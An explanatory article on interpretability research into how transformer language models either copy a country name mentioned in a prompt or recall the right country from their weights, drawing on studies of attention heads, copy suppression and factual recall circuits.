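# Copying and recall in transformers: when a model repeats a country from the prompt without linking it to the city

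## Three ways a model can arrive at the same country name

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until it predicts well what comes next. The weights also come to store many facts, so a model will usually complete "Lyon is in the country of" with "France". The rest of the prompt, the text that a user supplies, also affects the output. If the prompt already names a country, the model's answer may come from the weights, the prompt or both, and we can't tell which just from seeing that the answer is correct.

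Two short prompts show the difficulty:

> Lyon, France, is known for its food. Lyon is in the country of

> My neighbour likes films from Peru. Lyon is in the country of

A model that completes the France prompt with "France" could have arrived at the answer in three ways. It may have learned an association between Lyon and France in training, in which case the sentence about food made no difference. It may have used the words "Lyon, France" in that sentence as information about where Lyon is, which a model could do even with no stored facts about the city. Or it may have repeated "France" because the question called for a country and that word appeared a few words earlier. Trying the same kind of prompt on a thousand other cities, each with its correct country, would not distinguish these explanations, because all three predict correct answers every time.

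The Peru prompt contains nothing about where Lyon is. A model answers "France" if it recalls the country from its weights, and "Peru" if it repeats whichever country is in the prompt.

A model can arrive at a country name by recall, relational reading or dummy copying. In recall, the model produces an answer from an association that training stored in its weights. In relational reading, it takes an answer from the prompt because the prompt links that answer to the queried entity, the thing the question is about (here Lyon). In dummy copying, it names an entity because that entity appears in the prompt, without using the entity's relation to the queried entity. A mentioned entity is a candidate answer that appears in the prompt, such as Peru.

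| Route | Answer to the France prompt | Answer to the Peru prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | France | France |
| Relational reading | France | none, since the prompt links Lyon to no country |
| Dummy copying | France | Peru |

These definitions classify an answer by where it comes from, whether or not it is correct. Dummy copying gives a correct answer when the copied country happens to be the right one. Relational reading gives a wrong answer if the prompt places Lyon in Peru, and recall does so if the weights hold a wrong association.

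### Tokens, scores and layers

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common names are often a single token, but rarer ones are split into several, and an experiment may then score only the first. For instance, *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses "Abu" to stand for Abuja, the capital of Nigeria.

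At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit, here written ℓ. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(ℓ(w)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v))

where w is the token of interest and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The software then selects a next token, either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Only differences between logits matter. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, it is about 2.7 times as probable, and if the gap is 5, about 150 times.

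Niu and colleagues measured how a mention moves these scores in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with public weights that Meta released in 2024. One set of their results concerns cities and countries. They compared the question alone, the bare prompt, with the same question after a true sentence about a different city and its country. On the bare prompt the right country had an average logit of 19.56 and the other city's country 9.84. After the extra sentence, the other country rose to 14.37. The right one also rose, to 20.73, and kept a comfortable lead: its average probability was 81%, against about 3% for the mentioned country, which had started from roughly 0.6%. (The average logits do not convert exactly into the average probabilities, because softmax is not linear and a few close contests can dominate the average.)

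Repeating the experiment with a single random word in place of the sentence helps to explain why a copied answer would be a country rather than any earlier word. The random word gained 3.79 logits from appearing in the prompt, not much less than the 4.53 that the mentioned country gained. But it rose only from 3.68 to 7.47, far too low to compete. The question already favours country names, so mentioning a country adds to a score that is already high. Dummy copying in this sense is compatible with some sensitivity to the question, but it does not involve linking the particular country to the city.

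Between the input and the logits lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a code for the token itself, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Within a layer the attention heads act first and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) second. If x is the residual stream on entering the layer, then

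x′ = x + Σ h(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads h, and x″ passes to the next layer. An attention head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and writes something derived from them at the current position. Heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another, so the word "Peru" can affect the prediction after "country of" only by way of attention. An MLP layer transforms the vector at one position at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the last position into logits.

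Copying and recall do not divide cleanly between attention and the MLP layers, because attention takes part in both. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) summarises earlier research that locates facts from training in the MLP layers, and later findings that attention heads extract those facts from the position of the subject, such as "Poland" in a question about Poland's capital.

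Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can pass the output of one head through the unembedding and see how much that head adds directly to each of the logits for "France" and "Peru". The result is only partial, because later layers also process the outputs of earlier ones, but it makes precise the idea that several components contribute to one answer.

### Why "context against memory" is too coarse

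Much of the research on this subject classifies answers as coming either from the context (the prompt) or from memory (the weights). Yu and colleagues, for example, used prompts that contained a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They counted an answer as in-context if the output included "London" and as memorized if it included "Warsaw".

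This classification is reasonable for studying which source prevails when the two disagree, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at "London". The model may have used the sentence as a statement about Poland, or it may have repeated the only city in the prompt, and the in-context class includes both possibilities. The answers can't distinguish between them because all 62,992 prompts put the false capital in a sentence about the queried country.

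Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a dataset with the necessary contrast. For each question, they wrote two sentences containing the same wrong answer. One question asks which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica). One sentence mentions "Americas" as a source of heirloom seeds, with no connection to the ridge, much as Peru appears in the sentence about films. The other places Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas. But the study uses only two terms, "copy" and "recall", and "copy" covers any output of the wrong answer from the prompt, with or without a link. The researchers also instructed the models to copy an answer from the context if one was present. They acknowledge that this may shape the choice they were studying, so their results are weak evidence of what a model does without that instruction.

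*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary differently. It defines contextual knowledge as whatever follows from the prompt, and parametric knowledge as everything else in the output. A neighbour's taste in films implies nothing about where Lyon is, so if a model answered "Peru", this definition would class the answer as parametric, along with genuine recall. "France" in reply to the France prompt would count as contextual even if the model had ignored the opening sentence and relied only on its weights. Tao and colleagues say explicitly that their classes describe outputs and that they assume nothing about how a model stores knowledge. The distinction between context and memory therefore groups dummy copying with relational reading under one definition and with recall under another, so two studies that report how often models "use the context" may be counting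 different things.

The word "irrelevant" is similarly imprecise. Niu and colleagues consider a question about which continent Greece is on, and four sentences that might precede it: that Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia, that Greece is in Asia, and Chomsky's nonsense sentence about colourless green ideas. All four could be called irrelevant in the common sense, because none contains the information needed for a correct answer. However, the sentence about Japan names a continent that the model could copy, the sentence about Greece falsely links Greece to a continent, and the other two mention no continent.

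### Names for the behaviour, and the nearest evidence

"Dummy copying" is an informal name, and published work describes the behaviour, or something close to it, in other terms. Research on the internal circuits of models generally uses the term "copying". One much-studied form is induction, in which a repeated cue triggers the copy. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) illustrates induction with a text that begins with the name "Nathan" and later breaks off after a capital N, where GPT-2 becomes much more confident that "athan" comes next. The Peru prompt has no such cue, because nothing that came just before "Peru" recurs at the end.

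Distraction is a broader term for any harm that unhelpful material in the prompt does to an answer, including errors in arithmetic where no copying need be involved. The closest match is contextual entrainment, the name that Niu and colleagues gave to the rise in a token's score merely because the token appeared earlier in the prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, write it as a difference of log-probabilities. With q for the question, c for the text before it and w for a token in c, the quantity is

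Δ = log P(w | c, q) − log P(w | q)

For the Peru prompt, w is "Peru", c is the sentence about films and q is the unfinished sentence about Lyon. A positive Δ means the mention made "Peru" more probable than on the bare prompt. Δ can be positive even when "France" remains much more probable than "Peru". Entrainment is therefore a change in a score, while dummy copying in the full sense is a way the model arrives at its answer.

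In Liu and Chu's example of entrainment, putting the sentence "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" raises the probability of "France". This is very close to the Peru prompt, but the sentence about Paris pairs a city with its country, as the question asks the model to do, so a model might be continuing a pattern as well as repeating a word. The random words that Niu and colleagues used have no such pattern, but they also differ from the Peru prompt because they are not countries.

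Much of the remaining evidence concerns capitals, as in the prompts of Yu and colleagues, or less similar relations, such as fruits and their colours. A country usually has one capital, whereas thousands of cities share one country, so a city-to-country question has fewer possible answers than a country-to-capital question, and many of them are very common words. Models probably behave similarly with countries as they do with capitals, but the size of an effect may differ. Niu and colleagues report figures for cities and countries, quoted above, but their list of selected relations, which gives sample sizes and question templates, omits that relation.

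### Several routes in one answer

A model can use more than one route at once. The layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, so one head may raise the logit for "Peru" while other components raise the one for "France". In most cases, then, it is more useful to measure how much each route contributed than to look for a single route.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, offer a way of putting a number on part of this. Their prompts pair a true sentence with a parallel question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". No sentence in the prompt is false, and the prompt makes no claim about China's capital, so a shift towards "Tokyo" cannot come from obeying a false statement about China. They take the margin between the right answer and the mentioned one,

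M = ℓ(right answer) − ℓ(mentioned answer)

and subtract the margin with the extra sentence from the margin on the bare prompt. They count a case only if the bare prompt favours the right answer and the extra sentence cuts the margin by at least 0.5.

Applied to the city-and-country averages of Niu and colleagues, the calculation gives a margin of 9.72 on the bare prompt and 6.36 after the sentence about another city. The margin fell by 3.36 because the mentioned country gained 4.53 while the right country gained 1.17. The right country's gain can't come from copying, since the added sentence didn't mention that country. Niu and colleagues suggest that a parallel example can clarify what kind of answer is wanted. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football" when the prompt stood alone, but after a sentence about Russian in Russia,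 the leading candidates had to do with Spanish. A mention of another country can therefore both support recall of the right answer and compete with it in the same prompt.

The margin is also useless for the France prompt, because the right answer and the mentioned answer are the same token. Whatever recall, relational reading or dummy copying adds goes to that token's logit. Most of the experiments therefore put a wrong answer in the prompt. When the mentioned answer is right, telling the routes apart requires comparing prompts or examining the components that produced the score.

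## How attention heads copy a word and how a model recalls a fact

Attention heads that copy a country's name from the prompt can raise its score, and so can components that retrieve the name from the weights. Researchers have traced both processes by examining models one head or layer at a time. They use the term "circuit" for a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, because its 12 layers of 12 heads each are few enough to examine individually. A head's label usually gives its layer and then its number, both counted from zero, so head 10.7 is in the eleventh layer.

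### The two halves of an attention head

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe the two operations of an attention head with a matrix each. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines how much weight the head gives to each position, and the OV matrix (for "output" and "value") determines what it writes. If x is the residual stream at the last position and xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, then

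score(i) = xᵀ W_QK xᵢ

a(i) = exp(score(i)) / Σ exp(score(j))

output = Σ a(i) W_OV xᵢ

where the sums run over all positions up to the last. (The full formula also divides the scores by a constant.) The weights a(i) add up to 1.

A toy model shows how copying works. Suppose the residual stream holds just three numbers, one each for "France", "Peru" and "films", and the logits are simply those numbers. The code for "Peru" is (0, 1, 0) and the code for "films" is (0, 0, 1). Let the OV matrix multiply any vector by 3. At the end of the prompt about the neighbour who likes films from Peru, say the head gives a weight of 0.6 to "Peru", 0.1 to "films", and the remaining 0.3 to words that this tiny vocabulary leaves out. It writes

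0.6 × 3 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.1 × 3 × (0, 0, 1) = (0, 1.8, 0.3)

The head raises the logit for "Peru" by 1.8 and the logit for "films" by 0.3, and leaves the logit for "France" unchanged. If other components have already given "France" a logit of 9 and "Peru" a logit of 5, the head brings "Peru" to 6.8 and the model still answers "France".

This calculation doesn't involve Lyon. With the same attention weights, the head would add 1.8 to the logit of "Peru" after a question about the neighbour's favourite food, or after a sentence that places Lyon in Peru. The question can affect the result only by changing the attention weights or what earlier layers have added to the vector at "Peru". The same is true in a real model, although the vectors are much longer and a copying head's OV matrix has to turn a word's code into the direction that raises the logit of that same word.

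Dummy copying and relational reading could therefore use the same copying head. They would differ in why the head gave so much weight to "Peru".

### Induction

Induction is copying triggered by a repeated cue, and it requires two heads in different layers. Suppose a text contains "Kofi Annan" and later "Kofi" again. A previous-token head at "Annan" attends mostly to the word before it and writes information about "Kofi" into the residual stream at "Annan". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Kofi" gives a high score to any position marked as following "Kofi". It therefore attends to "Annan", and its OV matrix raises the logit for "Annan". A single head could not do this because the vector at "Annan" initially contains no information about the word before it.

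Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens to identify induction heads. Two heads in their circuit attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raised its logit. The model can't have stored any facts about random sequences, so this kind of copying does not depend on recall.

Strict induction cannot produce "Peru" in the prompt about films because that prompt has no repeated cue. But it could contribute to Zheng and Shi's results, because their prompt about the capitals of Japan and China ends in "is", which also comes before "Tokyo". An induction head could make "Tokyo" more likely for that reason alone, without any general tendency to repeat words from the prompt. A distracting sentence that shares the question's wording therefore tests both kinds of copying at once.

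### Copying a name in GPT-2 small

Copying without a repeated cue is called parroting. In the best-studied example, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences like this from 15 templates. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, by an average margin of 3.56.

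The researchers worked backwards from the logits. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and measured the change in the margin. This method, called path patching, is a form of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen routes. The margin dropped sharply when they replaced the contribution of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0.

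At the end of the prompt, these name-mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. For each of the three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

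A name mover's OV matrix would copy "John" just as well, so the choice of "Mary" comes from the attention weights. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John". Most of the signal concerns the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself.

In effect, the circuit finds the name that occurs only once, so repeating the right name can easily cause an error. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that did this, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They did not work out everything the circuit does on these longer prompts, but the result suggests that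 a model can usually pick the right word from a prompt using a cue as shallow as repetition, with little use of who gave what to whom.

### Copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2024), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it does the same with nearly any word.

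In the prompt "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared. The QK matrix of head 10.7 matches this prediction against the words in the text, so the head attends to "love". Its OV matrix then lowers the logit for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more probable.

Both halves of the head fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the OV matrix lowered most. For 95.7%, when given a prediction of the token, the head gave its highest attention score to that same token. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except these two operations, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

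If a similar head is active in the Peru prompt, it should lower the score for "Peru" once other heads have begun to raise it. It should also lower the score for "France" when the prompt opens with "Lyon, France, is known for its food", even if the model recalled the answer entirely from its weights, because the head responds to a predicted word that appears in the text, whichever component predicted it. Both effects are inferred from how head 10.7 works, but the sentences about Mary and John offer a direct parallel. There, the head lowers the score for the right answer, though not by enough to change the outcome.

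Even if a model has a copying head, mentioning a word may not raise its final score, because other heads can suppress the copying. The contextual entrainment that Niu and colleagues measured is the effect left after any suppression. The balance between copying and suppression may also vary between models. McDougall and colleagues found suppression heads in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters, and weaker ones in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

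### From the subject to the answer

Recall begins at the subject, the words that name the entity the prompt asks about. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) studied this stage with causal tracing. In this method, the researcher runs the model on a prompt with a garbled subject, then restores the original activations one at a time. If the right answer returns, the restored activation contained information the answer depends on.

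Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe the main finding as subject enrichment, in which early MLP layers look up facts about the subject and add them to the residual stream at the subject's last token. For Lyon, the resulting vector might contain information about France, the Rhône and cooking. No position can read from a later one, so when the question comes after the name, the lookup cannot depend on words such as "country of".

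*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva and colleagues, 2023) describes the remaining steps, which Chughtai and colleagues also summarise. Information about the relation, here "is in the country of", moves to the last position. Attention heads in later layers then extract the matching attribute from the subject's position.

It is less clear exactly where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues changed the model's answers by editing the weights in the layers they had identified. But Chughtai and colleagues cite later work which found that a successful edit doesn't reliably show where the fact is stored, and evidence that such edits are less precise than they first seemed.

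### Adding up the answer for the Colosseum

Chughtai and colleagues examined the extraction step in detail, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found that several mechanisms each add to the logits and that no single one is reliable. The right answer gets the highest logit because all of them raise it.

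They compare this to checking whether a number is divisible by 6. A program could add 1 to a total if the number is even, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and answer "true" if the total exceeds 1.5, which happens only when the number passes both checks.

To find the mechanisms, they passed each component's output through the unembedding, a method called direct logit attribution. They also split each head's contribution by the position it came from. In a prompt this short, the two main sources are the subject, "The Colosseum", and the relation, "is in the country of". They called a head a subject head if, on average, the subject contributed more than ten times as much as the relation to the logit of the right answer, a relation head if the relation contributed more than ten times as much as the subject, and a mixed head otherwise.

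Subject heads extract facts about the subject whatever the question is. Head 17.2 produces "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" when applied to the vector at "Colosseum". Another head, which normally extracts an athlete's sport, produces "fight" from the same vector.

Relation heads raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. In the lists Chughtai and colleagues give for the Eiffel Tower, the strongest relation head raised "England" and "Netherlands" more than "France", and also raised "Germany", "Finland", "Italy" and "Norway". Changing the subject barely changed these heads' output, so the list for the Colosseum should be much the same. The MLP layers at the last position had a similar effect. For the Eiffel Tower, their 50 highest-scoring tokens had "Niger" at the top and included "Peru", but not "France".

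Mixed heads take something from each source. Two of them contributed these amounts to the logits for "Italy" and "Rome":

| Head | Word | From "The Colosseum" | From "is in the country of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.22 | Italy | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 |
| 23.22 | Rome | 0.722 | 0.220 | 0.938 |
| 26.8 | Italy | 0.963 | 0.109 | 1.072 |
| 26.8 | Rome | 1.110 | 0.095 | 1.206 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums, presumably because of the word "Fact" at the start of the prompt.) Head 26.8 alone would produce "Rome", but adding the two heads together gives 2.33 for "Italy" and 2.14 for "Rome", so the right answer scores higher.

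In the model's final ranking, "Italy" came first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third, while "Egypt" was 14th and "ancient" 34th. Of the top three, only "Italy" fits both the subject and the relation, since "Rome" fits just the subject and "Albania" just the relation. Albania's rank shows that a wrong country can rank very high even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so experiments on copying should attribute to a mention only what it adds to the country's score on the same prompt without the mention.

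Across all 106 prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. Chughtai and colleagues also cut each mechanism's direct path to the logits and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. The table shows the results for "is in the country of", with losses converted to typical probabilities on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

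| Direct path removed | Average loss | Equivalent probability of the right country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 60% |
| MLP layers | 1.57 | 21% |
| Subject heads | 1.79 | 17% |
| Mixed heads | 2.42 | 9% |
| Relation heads | 4.13 | 2% |

Removing the relation heads did the most damage, even though they do not favour the right country over other countries. This is probably because, without them, nothing favours countries as a group, and other words associated with the subject, such as "Rome", overtake the right country. However, only seven prompts used this relation, and the order was different for other relations. For questions about an athlete's sport, removing the MLP layers did the most damage.

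The division between subject and relation heads was also less clear in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. Its relation heads often favoured the right answer while attending only to the relation words. One such head lost this preference on questions about sports when the researchers blocked attention from the relation words to the subject. Earlier heads had evidently copied facts about the athlete into the positions of the relation words.

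### Whether a mentioned country gains an extra advantage

After "country of", relation heads raise the score of "Peru" whether or not the prompt mentions Peru. Chughtai and colleagues' additive account therefore suggests that a country mentioned in the prompt might get two boosts, one for being a country and one for being a word in the prompt. They did not test this, because they left out prompts in which the model could copy the answer, such as a question about which city the Sydney Opera House is in.

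Let r be the amount that relation heads and MLP layers add to every country, s the amount that recall adds to the right country, and c the amount that a word gains from appearing in the prompt. If these simply add up, and everything else is equal, the logits after the sentence about Peruvian films are

ℓ(France) = r + s

ℓ(Peru) = r + c

ℓ(films) = c

The margin between "France" and "Peru" is s − c. The term r cancels, so the relation heads raise the score of "Peru" only relative to words that are not countries. With r = 8, s = 6 and c = 4, the scores are 14 for "France", 12 for "Peru" and 4 for "films". Without the relation heads and MLP layers, "Peru" and "films" would tie at 4.

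The measurements by Niu and colleagues fit this fairly well, since mentioning a country raised its logit only 0.74 more than mentioning a random word raised that word's logit. Countries may have a real extra advantage, but the country appeared in a full sentence and the random word appeared alone, so the comparison can't show why the gains differed.

For a true extra advantage, the question would have to strengthen the copying, making c larger for countries than for other words. The QK half of a head could do this by giving more weight to country names when the question is about countries. Head 17.2 in Pythia-2.8b behaves somewhat like this, giving more weight to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases. Copy suppression could have the opposite effect, because relation heads raise the score for "Peru" at the last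 position, and a suppression head lowers the scores of words that are both predicted there and present in the prompt.

The additive account thus predicts no extra advantage over the right answer, and plausible departures from it could either raise or lower that advantage. An experimenter could measure the effect by keeping the sentence about Peru fixed and comparing how much it raises "Peru" when the question that follows is about a country and when it is about a sport.

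### Copying as a step in recall

A model can copy a country's name as part of recalling its capital. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". In GPT-2 small, heads 9.8 and 10.0 attend mainly to the country's name and copy it to the last position. The researchers tracked this with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream to logits after each layer as though the model ended there. In these logits, the country becomes noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10.

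MLP layer 10 makes the switch from the country to the capital. When Lv and colleagues converted the layer's output to logits on its own, it did not noticeably favour either word. They then used regression to split the output into two parts, one that strengthens or weakens what the attention heads have written and one that the MLP layer adds. Within the plane defined by the directions for the country and the capital, the added part had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from the country to the capital (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.361 for the layer's whole output.

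Lv and colleagues call this process argument passing because the heads supply the country as the input, or argument, of a function, and the MLP layer turns it into the capital. They report similar results for questions about which company makes a product, and in larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

This finding makes dummy copying harder to find. A head that attends to a country's name and raises the name's score in the middle layers may be carrying out a step in recalling something else. Head 10.0 is also one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, so it takes part in both copying names and recalling capitals. Head 9.8 does more than copy, since its OV matrix can turn some country names directly into their capitals.

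Argument passing could also cause an error that counting copied words would miss. Suppose a prompt mentions Peru and then asks for the capital of France. If heads sensitive to country names copied "Peru" forward along with "France", the MLP layer might push the answer towards "Lima". The mention of Peru would have caused the mistake, even though "Lima" isn't in the prompt. This is an inference, because Lv and colleagues' basic prompts name only one country.

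The evidence may not apply to questions that give a city and ask for its country. Chughtai and colleagues argue that recall mechanisms work in one direction, from subject to attribute. They offer this as a partial explanation of the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. A model may therefore have a circuit that recalls "Paris" from "France" without having one that recalls "France" from "Paris".

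### Stored relations and answers in the prompt

The work on argument passing builds on *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compares recall with copying more directly. In the paper, a task is abstractive if the answer does not appear in the prompt and extractive if it does. One abstractive prompt contains a worked example about the capital of Somalia, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, "Poland" is the top token from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" replaces it at layer 19.

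The extractive version begins with two extra sentences, "The capital of Somalia is Mogadishu. The capital of Poland is Warsaw." With these added, "Warsaw" is the top token from layer 16, and "Poland" is never the top token at any layer. The model seems to skip the conversion from country to capital when it can take the answer from the prompt.

Merullo and colleagues also showed that the conversion can work outside its original setting. They inserted the MLP outputs from the Polish prompt into GPT-2 medium while it processed meaningless repeated text such as "table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". Across the countries tested, the insertion made the correct capital the top answer in 21.3% of cases and moved it on average from about tenth place to third. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect, perhaps because the model only weakly associated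 the country with its capital.

The researchers then removed MLP layers, starting from the top of the model. In one test, which used lists of coloured objects, the abstractive and extractive prompts differ only in whether one letter is capitalised. In the abstractive version, the worked example gives its answer as "Silver", so the model should answer the next question with "Brown", although the list contains only "brown". In the extractive version, the example gives "silver", and the model can copy "brown" unchanged. When the researchers removed 24 MLP layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 73 percentage points (to 1%) on the abstractive version but by only 17 points on the extractive one. The questions about capitals showed the same contrast.

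This is good evidence that the later MLP layers matter much more for applying a stored relation than for repeating a word. But the BLOOM figures concern capital letters, not facts about the world. In the questions about capital cities, the extractive prompt states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A model could therefore answer by relational reading, so the contrast does not isolate dummy copying.

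The abstractive prompts are also relevant to dummy copying because their worked example mentions a wrong capital, Mogadishu. If a model with missing MLP layers often answered "Mogadishu", that would suggest that it copies when recall fails. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model made that error or a different one.

### What happens when researchers remove a head

Removing a component can understate how much an answer depends on it, because other components can make up for the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the margin between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, because backup heads later in the model began to copy the right name. McDougall and colleagues found that suppression heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, since they had less copying to suppress with the name movers gone. Chughtai and colleagues tried to limit this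 problem by cutting only the direct paths to the logits.

The circuit for names has 26 heads, and with everything else knocked out it still reproduces 87% of the model's average margin. However, the full model evidently has other ways of doing the task. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the isolated circuit and the full model differently. When they removed the worst set they found, the two margins differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original margin of 3.56.

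Finding a circuit shows that a model can reach an answer by a particular route, but not how often the answer depends on it. The prompts in these experiments are too selective to measure that. Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model already ranked the right answer in its top ten. Lv and colleagues built their 225 basic prompts from 15 countries and 15 templates. Neither set includes a wrong country that the model could copy, and the sentences about Mary and John involve no stored fact for the model to recall.

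Circuits can also change with scale. McDougall and colleagues report that the mechanism for copying names in GPT-2 small does not carry over to Llama 2, so Niu and colleagues had to search newer models from scratch for the heads behind contextual entrainment. General operations such as copying, suppression and enrichment are more likely to recur than particular heads or layers. Measuring how often a model copies a country instead of recalling the right one requires behavioural tests, with prompts that mention a wrong country and ask about a city whose country the model can recall.

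## What happens when the mentioned word has nothing to do with the question

The clearest test of dummy copying is a prompt like the one about Peruvian films, which mentions a candidate answer but gives no reason to use it. Early tests of this kind used BERT, a model that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put a misleading word, which they called a misprime, before a simple sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They found that misprimes easily distracted BERT, which might fill this blank with "talk". Later work also measures how much a mention changes a word's score when the model's answer stays the same.

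### How much a mention adds to a word's score

Niu and colleagues compared four kinds of text placed before a question. For a question about where Greece is, a related sentence states the same kind of fact about something else ("Japan is in Asia"). An irrelevant sentence states a different kind of fact ("Bananas are yellow"). Random text is a single word, such as "Promotion". A counterfactual sentence is a false version of the related one ("Japan is in Africa"). The facts came from LRE, a collection of simple relations such as countries and their capitals. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

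The averages for Llama-3.1-8B across all relations were as follows.

| Text before the question | Logit of the mentioned word | Gain | Change in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related sentence | 8.9 → 13.0 | 4.1 | +0.8 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 3.1 → 8.0 | 4.9 | −1.2 |
| Random word | 3.2 → 7.2 | 4.0 | −1.2 |

As with cities and countries, the mention added a similar amount to the word's score in each case, and the cases differed mainly in how likely the word was before the mention. The probability of the word from the related sentence rose from about 0.5% to 3%, while that of the random word rose from about 0.03% to 0.35%. Both are large relative increases, but neither would often change the model's answer.

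The gain from a random word was less stable in other models. It was 4.3 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, 1.9 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1.4 in GPT-2 XL. Liu and Chu restate the finding as the hypothesis that the log-probability of every token in the added text rises on average over the prompts in which that token appears. A mention could therefore lower a word's score in a particular prompt, for instance through copy suppression, without contradicting the hypothesis.

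False sentences had a larger effect than true ones in all five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mentioned word gained 4.7 from a false sentence and 3.7 from a true one. A mechanism that responded only to the presence of a word would treat "Japan is in Africa" and "Japan is in Asia" the same. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment occurs whatever the text means, but that meaning affects its size. Their false sentences were about a different entity from the one in the question, so the model had no false claim about Greece to accept.

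### The missing case of an unrelated country

None of the four conditions reproduces the Peru prompt. The irrelevant sentences came from relations with a different type of answer, so a question about a country never followed an unrelated sentence that named a country. The related sentences did name a country, but only as part of a parallel example.

One illustration comes closer. On the bare prompt "Greece is located on the continent of", Llama-3.1-8B gave "Europe" a probability of more than three quarters. Niu and colleagues then tried three additions that mention Asia and claim nothing about Greece:

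| Added text | Top answer | Its approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia." | Asia | 60% |
| "Asia is the largest continent in the world by both land area and population." | Europe | 50% |
| "Asia." | Europe | 70% |

The probabilities are read from bar charts. The sentence about the size of Asia is much like the one about Peruvian films, because both name a candidate answer without pairing it with another place. It made the right answer considerably less probable, but the right answer remained the most probable. The sentence about Iraq did put a wrong answer first, but it also gives the model a pattern to continue and repeats the words that come just before the answer. This is only one question, and Greece lies next to Asia, so "Asia" may be an unusually likely wrong answer.

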